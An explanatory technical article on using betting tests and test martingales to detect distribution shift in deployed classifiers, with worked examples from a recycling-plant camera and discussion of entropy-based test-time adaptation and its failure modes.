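# Betting tests for detecting distribution shift online and controlling the risk of model updates

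## A deployed model and a stream of inputs that may change

Distribution shift occurs when the data a machine-learning model receives after deployment differ from the data it was trained on. It is a common reason why a model that did well in testing does badly in use. Betting tests are statistical methods for detecting such a shift as it happens. A fictitious bettor stakes imaginary money against the hypothesis that nothing has changed, and the test raises an alarm once the money has grown enough. The same running total can help engineers decide whether to alter the model, and how much.

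For example, a recycling plant might have a camera above its conveyor belt. An image classifier assigns each photograph a probability for every class, such as glass, cardboard or clear plastic, and a mechanical arm sorts the item by the most probable class. The engineers trained the classifier on photographs taken through a clean lens. Over the following months, dust settles on the lens and the photographs become less sharp. The classifier has no output for "this picture is bad", so it keeps assigning probabilities to the same classes.

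In *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times*, Liu, Prinster and Orabona (2026) give typical examples of how inputs change: a camera lens degrades, a hospital gets a new scanner, or people gradually start asking a language model different things. They add that labels (the correct answers) usually arrive late or never, so a loss of accuracy can go unnoticed for a long time. At the plant, a worker gets a label by picking up the item and checking what it is.

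The source distribution p(x, y) describes how often each pair of photograph x and correct class y occurs in the data on which the engineers trained the model. The test stream is the sequence of photographs x₁, x₂, x₃, … that arrive in deployment, usually without their correct classes, and q(x, y) is the distribution behind it. The error rate that the engineers measured on held-out source photographs is a fair forecast of the error rate in deployment only while q equals p.

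### Three kinds of shift

*Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) gives compact definitions, which differ in what changes and what stays fixed.

In a covariate shift, the inputs change, q(x) ≠ p(x), while the relation of label to input stays the same, q(y | x) = p(y | x). The dusty lens is the standard example. Bar, Shaer and Romano (2024), in *Protected Test-Time Adaptation via Online Entropy Matching*, describe it as an unknown corruption function applied to a fresh source image, and they assume that the corrupted image has the same relation to its label as the clean one. This is an idealisation, because under a thick enough film of dust, glass and clear plastic look the same, and the image no longer determines the label as it did before.

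In a label shift, also called prior probability shift, the class frequencies change, q(y) ≠ p(y), but the distribution of inputs within each class stays the same, q(x | y) = p(x | y). For example, the belt may carry twice as much cardboard after the holidays, while the cardboard itself looks the same as before.

In a concept shift, the distribution of the photographs stays the same, q(x) = p(x), but the right answer for a given photograph changes, q(y | x) ≠ p(y | x). Suppose the plant's customer stops accepting black plastic trays, which now belong with the rejects. No monitor that examines only the photographs can detect this change, because their distribution has not changed.

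Real changes seldom fit only one of these categories. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, give the example of medical diagnosis, where an epidemic changes how many patients have a disease while mutations and partly effective vaccines change its symptoms. They argue that alarms should distinguish harmful shifts from benign ones. A covariate shift can be either. In *WATCH*, Prinster, Han and colleagues (2025) describe a model that predicts the risk of sepsis, a life-threatening infection, from a patient's age. A shift towards young adults is harmless because the training data contain plenty of them and their risk is low and easy to predict, but a shift towards patients much older than any in the training data can be very harmful.

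### Adapting the model without labels

The plant could collect and label new photographs and retrain the model, but this is slow and costs money. Test-time adaptation is quicker because it updates the deployed model on the unlabelled inputs as they arrive. Its most common form reduces prediction entropy, H = −Σ pₖ log pₖ, where pₖ is the probability that the model gives to class k. Entropy is high when the model is unsure. With two classes, an even split gives H ≈ 0.69 and a split of 99 to 1 gives H ≈ 0.06. In *Tent*, Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues (2020) observed on artificially corrupted images that low-entropy predictions were more often right, and that heavier corruption went with higher entropy. They reasoned that reducing entropy might also reduce the error.

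Tent changes only the network's normalisation layers. Such a layer subtracts a mean μ from each signal, divides by a standard deviation σ, multiplies by a scale γ and adds an offset β. For every batch of, say, 64 photographs, Tent recomputes μ and σ from the batch and makes its predictions. It then adjusts γ and β by a small gradient step that lowers the average entropy of those predictions, and uses the new values from the next batch on. γ and β make up less than 1% of the model's parameters, and the method uses no labels.

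On ImageNet-C, a benchmark of photographs degraded by noise, blur, fog and other corruptions, Wang and colleagues reached an error of 44.0%, compared with 49.9% from recomputing μ and σ alone. Later methods have improved on this result.

A useless classifier can minimise the entropy loss. If it gives probability 1 to "cardboard" for every photograph, its entropy is zero. *ZeroSiam* (2025) counts such constant outputs among the shortcuts that entropy minimisation may favour. Wang and colleagues knew that optimising on a single photograph can lead to this, so they optimised shared parameters over whole batches to prevent it. But updating shared parameters can also make the classifier assign a whole batch to one class.

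Minimising entropy can ruin a classifier even without a shift. Bar and colleagues drew one-dimensional inputs from two bell curves, centred at −1 and +1, one for each of two equally frequent classes. They started from the best possible classifier, which puts its boundary at 0, and left the data unchanged. The boundary that minimised entropy was far from 0, and the resulting classifier predicted −1 for every input. The classifier is uncertain about inputs near the boundary, so entropy falls when the boundary moves to where there are hardly any inputs.

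Nielen, Ambekar and colleagues (2026) explain in *Entropy Minimization without Model Collapse* how a shift can start a collapse before the model adapts. A trained network groups images of the same class into a cluster, and the decision boundary runs between clusters. A shift can push part of one cluster across the boundary into another. Adaptation usually leaves the boundary in place, so lowering the entropy tightens the mixed group instead of separating it, and each further step starts from more lopsided predictions. Under heavy fog on ImageNet-C, their network labelled 25.5% of images "geyser" before any adaptation, though only 0.2% were geysers. After entropy minimisation, it labelled 99.3% of the images "geyser".

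Adapting a model to new inputs can improve it at one site and make it useless at another. Nielen and colleagues trained a tumour classifier on tissue images from one hospital and applied it at others. At one of these, where 49.8% of images were normal, the classifier labelled 62.8% as normal before adaptation and 52.4% after. At another, the share labelled normal rose from 85.0% to 100.0%, although half of the images showed tumour.

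*Adapt in the Wild* (Niu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) names three conditions under which adaptation becomes unstable: several shifts mixed together, small batches, and class frequencies that vary along the stream. All three can occur within an afternoon in inputs from a conveyor belt. Results from Nielen and colleagues show the effect of the first condition. They ran Tent on the most severe level of ImageNet-C with a vision transformer, a common type of image network. Adaptation raised accuracy from 39.8% to 51.9% when each run contained one corruption, but lowered it to 33.1% when a single run mixed all fifteen.

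Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2025) point out in *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* that these failures often happen silently. A collapsed classifier is extremely confident, so anyone who mistook confidence for accuracy would think the adaptation had gone well. This is why there is interest in an independent monitor, which could also delay adaptation until there is evidence of a shift.

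### Why an ordinary test cannot simply be repeated

Suppose the engineers compare each day's photographs with source photographs, using a textbook test at the 5% level. If nothing has changed, the test gives a false alarm on one day in twenty, on average. Over twenty independent checks, the probability of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, about 64%. Over a hundred it is above 99%, so an alarm is almost certain by then even if the lens is clean.

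They might instead pool all the photographs so far and test again each day. Successive checks then share most of their data, so the false-positive probability rises more slowly, but it still becomes high. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026) reports a simulated school trial, with no true effect, in which the analyst checked the accumulating results up to 100 times and stopped at the first p-value below 0.05. The analyst found an "effect" in 37.6% of runs. According to *Always Valid Inference* (2015), the false-positive probability of such repeated testing can reach 100% if the test may run indefinitely.

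A valid fix is to divide the 5% false-alarm budget among all the checks that will ever take place. Podkopaev and Ramdas consider giving check number i the share 6/(π²i²), since these shares add up to one. The twentieth check then has a significance level of about 0.008%, so only a very dirty lens is likely to trigger it. In their simulations, this fix gave markedly looser bounds than a betting method, because dividing the budget doesn't account for how much the checks have in common. A betting test doesn't need to divide the budget because it keeps one running total of evidence, and a single inequality limits the chance that this total ever reaches the alarm threshold while nothing has changed.

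### Two demands on a monitor

Liu and colleagues require a monitor to keep false alarms rare however long it runs, and to detect a shift quickly no matter when the shift begins.

They make the first demand strict by requiring that, if nothing ever changes, the probability of ever raising an alarm is at most α, the false-alarm level. Much of the older literature, and some of the newest, uses a weaker requirement. For example, in *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting*, Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) control the average run length, the expected time to the first false alarm. A monitor with an average run length of 100,000 photographs may still be certain to raise a false alarm eventually. That can be acceptable if responding to one takes ten minutes of cleaning. It is less acceptable if an alarm may lead the operator to retrain or replace the model,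 as in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026).

The detection delay, the number of observations between the start of the shift and the alarm, measures how well a monitor meets the second demand. A delay of 600 observations lasts a minute in a stream of ten photographs a second, but a month in a clinic that takes twenty scans a day. Either demand is trivial to meet alone, because a monitor can avoid false alarms by never sounding and avoid delay by always sounding.

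### Three meanings of "risk control"

The literature on monitoring uses "risk" and "control" for three different promises, sometimes within one paper.

One is the limit on false alarms. If the monitored numbers still follow the source distribution, an alarm has probability at most α. This limit applies only to the monitor and doesn't restrict how many bottles end up among the cardboard.

A test can also monitor the deployed model's risk, meaning its expected loss, such as its error rate. Podkopaev and Ramdas's method raises an alarm when the evidence shows that the error on the test stream exceeds the source error by more than a tolerance. With a source error of 4% and a tolerance of two percentage points, that means an error above 6%. They prove that an alarm is unlikely while the error is within the tolerance, but not that the error will stay below 6% or that an alarm will soon follow if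 it doesn't. The method also needs labels for at least part of the stream. Zhang and colleagues' method needs only a few labels. Schirmer and colleagues' method needs none from the stream, but it relies on an assumption about how well the model's uncertainty separates its right answers from its wrong ones.

The remaining meaning is a limit on the chance of accepting a worse model when a rule decides whether to install a proposed replacement for the classifier. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) studies AI systems that go through many rounds of proposed improvements. It tests each candidate against the current system and spreads one error budget over every comparison that could arise.

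None of these guarantees implies the others. When the customer stops taking black trays, a monitor on the photographs can stay within its 1% false-alarm level while the arm missorts every tray. An alarm can also correctly report a shift that doesn't matter. Podkopaev and Ramdas found that one kind of betting test behaved much the same on two slow drifts in class frequency. In the first, a class grew from 10% to 45% of the data, which hardly affected the classifier's error. In the second, it grew from 50% to 85%, which raised the error substantially.

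Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, studied rules for approving a stream of changes to diagnostic software. A rule that allows each update to perform slightly worse than the current version can approve a long series of small losses. If each of ten updates lowers accuracy by half a percentage point, the tenth version is five points worse than the original. Feng and colleagues call this "bio-creep", a term from drug trials, and in their simulations it occurred regularly under simple approval rules. They also built rules that limit it, but they prove the error control only when the population and data source stay constant, which is not the case in a plant with a dusty lens.

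## How a betting test turns a stream of numbers into an alarm

Suppose a betting test receives one number u between 0 and 1 for each photograph from the recycling belt. In practice, u is the rank of the photograph's prediction entropy among the entropies of source photographs. The null hypothesis is that u is uniform on [0, 1] whatever the earlier values were, so it is as likely to fall between 0.1 and 0.2 as between 0.8 and 0.9. Suppose this holds as long as nothing has changed. If dust on the lens makes the classifier less certain, high values of u become more common, and a bettor who stakes money on high values should make money.

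### One bet per photograph

The bettor starts with wealth W₀ = 1. Before photograph number t arrives, the bettor picks a bet size λₜ between −2 and 2. Then uₜ arrives and the wealth becomes

Wₜ = Wₜ₋₁ × [1 + λₜ(uₜ − 1/2)].

A positive λ is a bet that u will exceed 1/2, a negative λ is a bet that it will fall short, and λ = 0 stakes nothing. The limits of ±2 keep the factor from becoming negative, so the bettor can lose everything but never go into debt. Ryu and Bhatt (2024), in *On Confidence Sequences for Bounded Random Processes via Universal Gambling Strategies*, give the general range of λ for a null hypothesis with mean m as −1/(1 − m) to 1/m. Debt must be ruled out because a gambler with unlimited credit can double the stake after every loss and is then sure to come out ahead eventually, even in a fair game. A profit made on credit is therefore not evidence against the null hypothesis.

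Bar and colleagues use this bet in their monitor. They took it from Vladimir Vovk, a computer scientist at Royal Holloway, University of London, who had used it to protect regression models against changes in their data.

The table follows three bettors through the same five photographs. Each keeps one λ throughout.

| u | Factor at λ = 1 | Wealth at λ = 1 | Wealth at λ = 2 | Wealth at λ = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
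| 0.9 | 1.4 | 1.40 | 1.80 | 0.60 |
| 0.7 | 1.2 | 1.68 | 2.52 | 0.48 |
| 0.8 | 1.3 | 2.18 | 4.03 | 0.34 |
| 0.3 | 0.8 | 1.75 | 2.42 | 0.40 |
| 0.95 | 1.45 | 2.53 | 4.60 | 0.22 |

Four of the five values are high, and the first bettor ends with about 2.53, which is weak evidence. In *The Language of Betting as a Strategy for Statistical and Scientific Communication* (2019), the statistician Glenn Shafer suggests that multiplying one's money by 5 might merit attention and a factor of 100 or 1,000 might count as conclusive.

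Shafer also describes an ordinary significance test as a bet. A test at the 5% level costs one dollar and returns either 20 dollars or nothing. Someone who runs such a test every day and reports the first success puts in a new dollar each day. If the success comes on day 20, the tester has paid 20 dollars to get 20 back. The bettor at the recycling plant puts in one dollar at the start and makes every later bet from the current balance.

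### Why the bettor must commit first

Suppose the null hypothesis is true and photograph t is about to arrive. The bettor already knows Wₜ₋₁ and has already chosen λₜ, so uₜ is the only unknown quantity, and its expected value is 1/2. Therefore

E[Wₜ | past] = Wₜ₋₁ × [1 + λₜ(E[uₜ | past] − 1/2)] = Wₜ₋₁.

The wealth starts at 1 and never becomes negative, and its expected next value equals its present value. Shafer, Shen and colleagues (2009), in *Test Martingales, Bayes Factors and p-Values*, call such a process a test martingale. The argument holds for any rule that computes λₜ from past values.

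The false-alarm guarantee fails if λₜ depends on uₜ. A bettor who sees u before betting can choose λ = 2 whenever u is above 1/2 and λ = −2 whenever it is below. The factor is then 1 + 2|u − 1/2|, which is never less than 1 and averages 1.5 even on clean data. Wealth typically passes 20 after about eight photographs, and a false alarm is certain.

In practice, peeking is usually less blatant. A programmer might compute λ from a batch of 64 photographs and then use it to bet on those same 64. An engineer might replay a recorded stream with ten different settings and report the one that earned the most. In both cases u has influenced the bet on u, so the equation above no longer holds. Bar and colleagues' algorithm prevents this by settling the bet on the current photograph before using that photograph to choose the next λ.

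The idea of measuring randomness by a bettor's capital goes back to the 1930s, when the French mathematician Jean Ville was studying Richard von Mises's proposal for defining probability. Von Mises wanted to use sequences in which the frequency of an outcome settles at a limit, and in which no rule for selecting trials based on earlier results can change that limit. Ville constructed sequences of heads and tails that meet both conditions, but in which the frequency of heads approaches its limit from one side only, which practically never happens with a real coin. *A Counterexample to Richard von Mises's Theory of Collectives* (Ville, 2005), an English translation of his texts from that decade, replaces the selection rule with a player who starts with one unit of capital and on each round bets a proportion of it that depends on the outcomes so far. A sequence fails the test if the player's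 capital grows without limit.

*Summary of the scientific work of Mr. Jean Ville* (Ville, 2009), written in 1955, traces the idea to a remark by Laplace. Someone who knows that a coin is biased, but not which way, can still gain an advantage by betting on two flips. Suppose the chance of heads is either 0.55 or 0.45, with equal probability. A gambler stakes one dollar on heads at even odds and, after a win, stakes the resulting two dollars on heads again. The probability of two heads is 0.2525 instead of 0.25, so the gambler gains one cent on average. The gain arises because heads on the first flip makes heads on the second slightly more likely.

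### From wealth to an alarm

The martingale property applies to one step at a time, but the false-alarm guarantee has to hold for as long as the monitor runs. Ville's inequality derives such a guarantee from the martingale property. For any test martingale and any c ≥ 1, the probability that the wealth ever reaches c is at most 1/c.

To see why, let the bettor stop playing as soon as the wealth reaches c. Stopping means choosing λ = 0 from then on, and the decision depends only on the past, so the stopped wealth is still a test martingale. Its expected value is therefore 1 at every time t. In the runs that have reached c by time t it is at least c, and in all other runs it is at least 0. Hence

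1 ≥ c × P(wealth reaches c by time t).

The probability is at most 1/c for every t, so the bound also holds for an endless run. Ryu and Bhatt describe the result as a sequential counterpart of Markov's inequality, which bounds the chance that a nonnegative quantity is large at one fixed time.

With c = 1/α, the alarm rule is to raise an alarm the first time W ≥ 1/α. The threshold is 20 for α = 5% and 100 for α = 1%. The engineers can check the wealth after every photograph.

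With λ fixed at 1, the inequality overstates the false-alarm probability only slightly. Each factor is at most 1.5, so wealth that crosses 20 lands between 20 and 30. In clean runs that never cross, the wealth dwindles towards zero. Since the expected stopped wealth is 1, the true false-alarm probability must lie between 1/30 and 1/20. With smaller bets on a short stream, it may be much lower.

The alarm rule uses the highest wealth so far, not the present wealth. Suppose the wealth climbs to 25 in March and is back at 3 in June. Shafer and colleagues show that one divided by the highest wealth so far is a valid p-value, here 0.04, so the March alarm is still valid. But quoting 25 in June as the present strength of the evidence would exaggerate it. They prove that there are systematic ways to shrink the maximum so that some honest bettor could always have kept at least that much money, which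 insures against losing a past gain.

### The bet that grows fastest

Every betting rule has the same false-alarm guarantee, so the rules differ only in how quickly they detect a shift. J. L. Kelly, a researcher at Bell Labs, explained why maximising expected wealth is a poor way to choose among them.

*A New Interpretation of Information Rate* (Kelly, 1956) describes a gambler who learns the results of baseball games over a private wire while he can still bet on them at even odds. The wire is noisy, so each message is right with probability q. Staking everything on every game maximises his expected capital. With q = 0.7, this is about 837 times the original sum after 20 games, but the probability that he has any money left is 0.7²⁰, or less than one in a thousand.

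Kelly therefore has the gambler bet a fixed fraction ℓ of his capital on each game. The capital then grows at a long-run rate of q log(1 + ℓ) + (1 − q) log(1 − ℓ) per game. This rate is highest when ℓ = 2q − 1, which is 40% of the capital when q = 0.7. Kelly maximises the expected logarithm because repeated bets multiply the capital, so the logarithms add up and the law of large numbers applies to their sum. His argument doesn't depend on how much the gambler values money. He notes that the rule would be wrong for a gambler who could bet only one dollar a week and could not reinvest his winnings, who should maximise his expected gain instead.

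The recycling plant's bettor reinvests everything, so Kelly's rule applies. Suppose dust changes the density of u from a flat 1 to q(u) = 1 + 1.2(u − 1/2), which raises the average u from 0.5 to 0.6. Integrating over this density gives the following results for bettors with different fixed λ.

| λ | Average factor | Average log growth per photograph | Photographs to reach a wealth of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
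| 0.6 | 1.06 | 0.046 | about 66 |
| 1.0 | 1.10 | 0.060 | about 50 |
| 1.2 | 1.12 | 0.062 | about 48 |
| 1.8 | 1.18 | 0.035 | about 85 |
| 2.0 | 1.20 | −0.007 | no steady growth |

The last line of the table illustrates Kelly's warning. At λ = 2, the expected wealth rises by 20% with every photograph because of a few extremely lucky runs, but the typical bettor slowly goes broke. The table also shows that λ only needs to be roughly right, since betting 1.0 instead of 1.2 delays the alarm by about two photographs.

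It is no coincidence that the best λ is exactly 1.2, the slope of the shifted density. The bet 1 + λ(u − 1/2) is nonnegative and integrates to 1 over [0, 1], so it is itself a probability density. More generally, Shafer shows that if P is the null distribution and S is a nonnegative bet with expected value 1 under P, then S × P is also a probability distribution, which he calls the alternative implied by the bet. Calling this alternative R gives S = R/P, so every such bet is a likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the outcome was under R and under P.

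If the data really come from Q, which R should the bettor use? A result known as Gibbs's inequality settles this. The bettor who uses R falls behind the one who uses Q by E_Q[log(Q/R)] per observation, and that quantity is never negative, because the logarithm is concave and so E_Q[log(R/Q)] ≤ log E_Q[R/Q] ≤ 0. The best bet is therefore Q/P, and its growth rate is

KL(Q‖P) = E_Q[log(Q/P)],

the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far Q lies from P. For the dusty lens it is about 0.062 in natural logarithms. A wealth of 20 needs log 20 ≈ 3.0, and 3.0 divided by 0.062 is about 48 photographs. A wealth of 100 takes about 74, so lowering the false-alarm level from 5% to 1% costs 26 more photographs.

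These delays are typical, but individual runs vary widely. After 48 photographs, the logarithm of the wealth has a mean of 3.0 and a standard deviation of about 2.3, so the wealth lies between 2 and 200 in roughly two out of three runs.

A straight-line bet also misses some shifts, because it responds only to the mean of u. Suppose the shift spreads half the values of u evenly over the lowest quarter of the range and the other half evenly over the highest quarter. The mean is still 1/2, so no choice of λ makes money on average. A bettor who knew this density would double the money with every photograph and pass 20 after five, while the straight-line bettor would probably never reach 20.

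### Null hypotheses with more than one distribution

So far the null hypothesis has been a single distribution, the uniform one, but often it includes many distributions. For example, the engineers may not mind if the classifier becomes more confident, and may want an alarm only if u tends to be high. The null hypothesis is then that the mean of u, given the past, is at most 1/2. The same bet still works if λ stays between 0 and 2. The expected factor is at most 1 under every distribution in the null hypothesis, so the wealth cannot rise on average. Statisticians call such a wealth process a test supermartingale, and Ville's inequality also applies to it.

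An e-process is even more general. Ram and Ramdas (2026), in *The optimal betting wealth growth rate*, define it as a nonnegative process whose expected value is at most 1 under every distribution in the null hypothesis, whenever the observer decides to stop. They describe it as a gambler's smallest wealth across separate games, one against each of these distributions. The alarm rule W ≥ 1/α has the same guarantee as before.

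In a 2026 article for the magazine *ERCIM News*, Larsson, Ramdas and Ruf report that a log-optimal single bet against a known alternative Q always exists, with no assumptions about the null hypothesis. They call it the numeraire. Repeating this bet every round isn't always the best way to grow wealth in a long game. A gambler can sometimes do better by betting on the first observation alone, then on the next two jointly, then on the next four, and so on.

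Ram and Ramdas found the best rate at which any strategy can grow the gambler's wealth when the observations are independent draws from one distribution, Q. They prove that this rate can be lower than the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence between Q and any member of the null hypothesis, which many researchers had taken to be the best rate. The gambler's bets must be fair under every member of the null hypothesis, which forces them to be fair under some other distributions too, and one of these may be closer to Q. In one of their examples, the smallest divergence is positive but no valid strategy can grow the gambler's wealth at all. They also give conditions under which the two rates agree. One is that the null hypothesis is weakly compact, as is the set of all distributions on [0, 1] with a mean of at most 1/2.

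When the null hypothesis is a single uniform distribution, none of this matters and the rate is KL(Q‖P). Ram and Ramdas also recall the known result that, as α becomes small, no sequential test can have an average delay much below log(1/α) divided by the divergence. A better test therefore could not make the wait much shorter than 48 photographs.

### Learning the bet size from the past

The bettor at the plant doesn't know that the slope is 1.2, or even whether the lens is dusty, so the bettor has to set the bet size using the values of u seen so far.

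Ville described a rule of this kind for coin tosses. After r heads in n tosses, the player bets the fraction (r + 1)/(n + 2) of the capital on heads and the rest on tails. The player therefore starts with an even split and then bets more on whichever side has come up more often. After n tosses, the player has at least 1/(n + 1) of the capital that the best fixed split, chosen with hindsight, would have produced. This shortfall is modest because capital grows exponentially under a good fixed split.

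Bar and colleagues use scale-free online gradient descent. The loss in round t is −log[1 + λₜ(uₜ − 1/2)], so a smaller loss means more wealth. Its slope with respect to λ is

gₜ = −(uₜ − 1/2) / [1 + λₜ(uₜ − 1/2)],

and the next bet size is

λₜ₊₁ = λₜ − γ gₜ / √(g₁² + … + gₜ²).

A high u makes the slope negative, which moves λ up, and a low u moves λ down. The square root shortens the steps as evidence accumulates. "Scale-free" means that multiplying all slopes by the same constant would leave the steps unchanged. The first step has length γ, whatever the value of u₁.

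At λ = 2, a single u of 0 would permanently reduce the bettor's wealth to zero, so Bar and colleagues set a limit D below 2. Once |λ| exceeds D, the algorithm changes λ only after a loss. They prove that λ then stays between −D − γ and D + γ, provided that γ is smaller than 2 − D. In their experiments, D is 1.8 and γ is about 0.072, so a single bet multiplies the bettor's wealth by about 0.064 at worst.

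On the five photographs from the first table, this bettor starts at λ = 0 and then bets 0.07, 0.10, 0.14 and 0.12. This bettor ends with a wealth of 1.07, compared with 2.53 for the bettor who happened to start at λ = 1.

The online Newton step is a faster learner. It divides by the sum of the squared slopes instead of its square root. A common version, written for this bet, is

λₜ₊₁ = λₜ − 2.22 gₜ / (1/4 + g₁² + … + gₜ²),

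followed by a cut back to the range from −1 to 1. Staying within half the permitted range keeps every factor at 1/2 or more. The sum in the denominator measures how sharply the loss curves, so the method takes large steps while it knows little and small ones later. On the same five photographs it jumps to λ = 1 after the first, stays there for three bets, and falls back to almost 0 after the single low value. It finishes with a wealth of 1.25.

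A third option, Thomas Cover's universal portfolio, avoids choosing a single λ. This investment strategy divides the initial dollar among bettors with every possible fixed λ and adds up their fortunes. Bettors with a poor λ go broke, and those with a good one end up with most of the total. Ville's rule for coins is a special case. The exact calculation takes longer with every observation, but Ryu and Bhatt constructed a close approximation that needs a constant amount of computation per step.

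### What a regret bound promises

Theorists judge such learners by their regret, which is the log wealth of the best fixed λ in hindsight minus the learner's own log wealth. Durand and Wintenberger (2025) explain in *Power comparison of sequential testing by betting procedures* that an upper bound on the regret gives a lower bound on the learner's wealth, which can be used to work out how soon the wealth must reach 1/α under a given kind of shift.

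For scale-free gradient descent, Bar and colleagues give the bound

regret ≤ [γ + (2D + γ)²/(2γ)] × √(g₁² + … + gₜ²),

which grows in proportion to √t. For the online Newton step and the universal portfolio, the bound grows only like log t. In both cases the regret per photograph shrinks to zero. According to a recent result listed on stats-map, a website of notes on statistics, every betting strategy with this property, within a fairly general class of e-processes, is log-optimal. In the long run, then, both kinds of learner grow as fast as if they had known the best λ from the start.

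A sorting plant cannot wait for the long run, and the bounds differ greatly over short streams. With D = 1.8 and γ = 0.072, the bracket in Bar and colleagues' bound is about 93.5. The slopes are typically about 0.3 in size, so the bound is nearly 30 × √t. For the dusty lens, the best fixed bettor's log wealth grows by 0.062 per photograph and exceeds this bound only after about 200,000 photographs. Until then, the theorem doesn't guarantee that the learner makes any profit. The universal portfolio's bound is log(t + 1), which guarantees an alarm at a wealth of 20 after about 126 photographs on a stream with average luck.

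Gradient descent performs much better than its guarantee. Replacing each slope by its average gives a rough estimate of 115 photographs before the alarm, a little over twice the delay of a bettor who knew the right λ. The square-root bound is therefore a poor guide to the detection delay, and engineers would do better to measure the delay at their own plant on recorded shifts.

Regret bounds hold for every possible sequence of u, with no assumption about probability, but they only compare the learner with the best fixed bettor. If the best fixed bettor earns nothing, a learner with tiny regret earns nothing either. This happens when a shift leaves the mean of u at 1/2, and it can also happen when a shift fades away. Durand and Wintenberger show that tests with this kind of bet can miss a shift forever if the average deviation from the null hypothesis shrinks faster than 1/n, where n is the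 number of observations. An older type of betting test, which subtracts a fixed penalty based on the largest variance the data could have, misses more shifts because its limit is 1/√n.

The regret also does not affect the bound on false alarms. Ville's inequality still holds for a learner that always bets in the wrong direction, although that learner detects nothing.

Finally, the best fixed λ is a weak benchmark when the shift changes over time or begins only after a long clean stretch. Suppose the dust raises u every morning, with density 1 + 1.2(u − 1/2), and the afternoon sun lowers it by the same amount, with density 1 − 1.2(u − 1/2). Over whole days the values of u average out to a uniform distribution, so the best fixed bet is to stake nothing. A bettor who changed sides at noon would gain 0.062 per photograph all day, but a learner can match the best fixed bettor and still gain nothing.

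## Using prediction entropy as the quantity to bet on

The bettor at the recycling plant has to reduce each colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, which consists of 150,528 numbers, to a single number between 0 and 1. It first computes the entropy of the classifier's prediction for the photograph, then converts that entropy to its relative position among the entropies of source photographs.

### From photograph to percentile

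Suppose the classifier has three classes and gives glass a probability of 0.9 and cardboard and clear plastic 0.05 each. The entropy is

H = −(0.9 log 0.9 + 0.05 log 0.05 + 0.05 log 0.05) ≈ 0.39.

For class probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the prediction entropy is about 1.03. This is close to the maximum of log 3 ≈ 1.10, which occurs when the classifier gives all three classes the same probability.

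The bet 1 + λ(u − 1/2) is fair only if u has a mean of 1/2, so the monitor converts the entropy H to u = F(H). Here F is the source distribution function, and F(h) is the fraction of source photographs with an entropy of at most h. If 70% of source photographs have an entropy of at most 0.39, the first photograph gets u = 0.70. If 98% have an entropy of at most 1.03, the second gets u = 0.98.

To see why u is uniform when nothing has changed, suppose 30% of source photographs have entropy at most h. Then u is at most 0.3 exactly when the new photograph's entropy is at most h, which has a 30% probability if that photograph comes from the source distribution. The same holds for every other fraction, so u is uniform on [0, 1]. Statisticians call this conversion the probability integral transform. It works for any continuous score and depends only on how the score ranks the photographs, so computing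 entropy with base-2 instead of natural logarithms would leave every u the same.

The argument assumes that the engineers know F exactly. In practice they estimate it from a limited reference sample, and the bettor can profit from the estimation error. The argument also does not account for dependence between successive photographs. If the camera photographs each bottle three times, similar values of u arrive in threes, and a bettor who notices this can make money on clean data.

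Tied entropies can also raise the mean of u without any shift. A very confident network may give many photographs an entropy that the computer rounds to exactly zero. If this happens to 20% of source photographs, they all get u = 0.2, and the mean of u rises from 0.5 to 0.52. *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales* (Kuang and Xia, 2026) breaks ties with random numbers. Here that means replacing each tied 0.2 with a random value between 0 and 0.2, which makes u uniform again.

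### Why entropy is a popular choice

Entropy needs no labels and takes almost no extra computation, since the classifier has already computed the probabilities. It also tends to be higher when the classifier is wrong. Gogulapati (2026), in *ShiftGuard*, trained a network on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. The network misclassified 7.1% of the test images, and a randomly chosen misclassified image had higher entropy than a randomly chosen correct one about 92% of the time. Setting aside the most uncertain 15% of the images reduced the error rate on the rest to 2.1%. These figures come from one training run on clean images, so they don't show how well entropy tracks error under a shift.

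Severe image corruption changes entropy quickly. Kuang and Xia used the prediction entropy of a small pretrained network to monitor a stream of corrupted CIFAR-10 images, with clean images as the reference sample. They tried 15 kinds of corruption at the highest severity. With 50 reference images, a test that bet on the ranks of the entropies raised an alarm within 20 corrupted images in 80% of trials.

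Schirmer and colleagues point out, however, that Bar and colleagues' monitor detects changes in entropy whether or not the model has become less accurate.

### Betting on the spread as well as the mean

The straight-line bet earns money only if the mean of u moves away from 1/2. Suppose the monitored score has a standard normal distribution on source data, and a shift doubles its standard deviation. The share of u below 0.1 or above 0.9 rises from 20% to about 52%. The increase is equal at both ends, so the mean of u is still 1/2 and no λ makes money on average.

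Something similar could happen to entropy if a new lamp washes out some photographs and casts deep shadows on others. The classifier might confidently label the washed-out photographs as clear plastic but make low-confidence predictions on the shadowed ones.

Kuang and Xia call u − 1/2 the order feature and add a dispersion feature,

d = |2u − 1| − 1/2.

|2u − 1| measures how far u lies from the middle, on a scale from 0 to 1. If u is uniform, so is |2u − 1|, and d has a mean of zero. The bettor can then use the factor 1 + λd with λ between −2 and 2, as before. For a normal score whose standard deviation grows from 1 to σ, the mean of d is 2 arctan(σ)/π − 1/2, which is about 0.205 for σ = 2. With the best fixed λ, about 1.6, log wealth grows by roughly 0.18 per photograph, so wealth reaches an alarm threshold of 20 after about 17 photographs.

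The engineers don't know in advance which kind of shift will come, so they can split the initial dollar between an order bettor and a dispersion bettor. If W₁ and W₂ are the wealths of two bettors who each started with a full dollar, the combined wealth is

W = (W₁ + W₂)/2.

The average W of two test martingales is also a test martingale, so the false-alarm guarantee stays the same. W is at least half of the larger wealth, so log W is below the better bettor's log wealth by at most log 2 ≈ 0.69. In the dusty-lens example, log wealth grows by 0.062 per photograph, so making up this shortfall takes about 11 photographs. For the doubled standard deviation, it takes about four. With m bettors and equal shares, the shortfall is at most log m.

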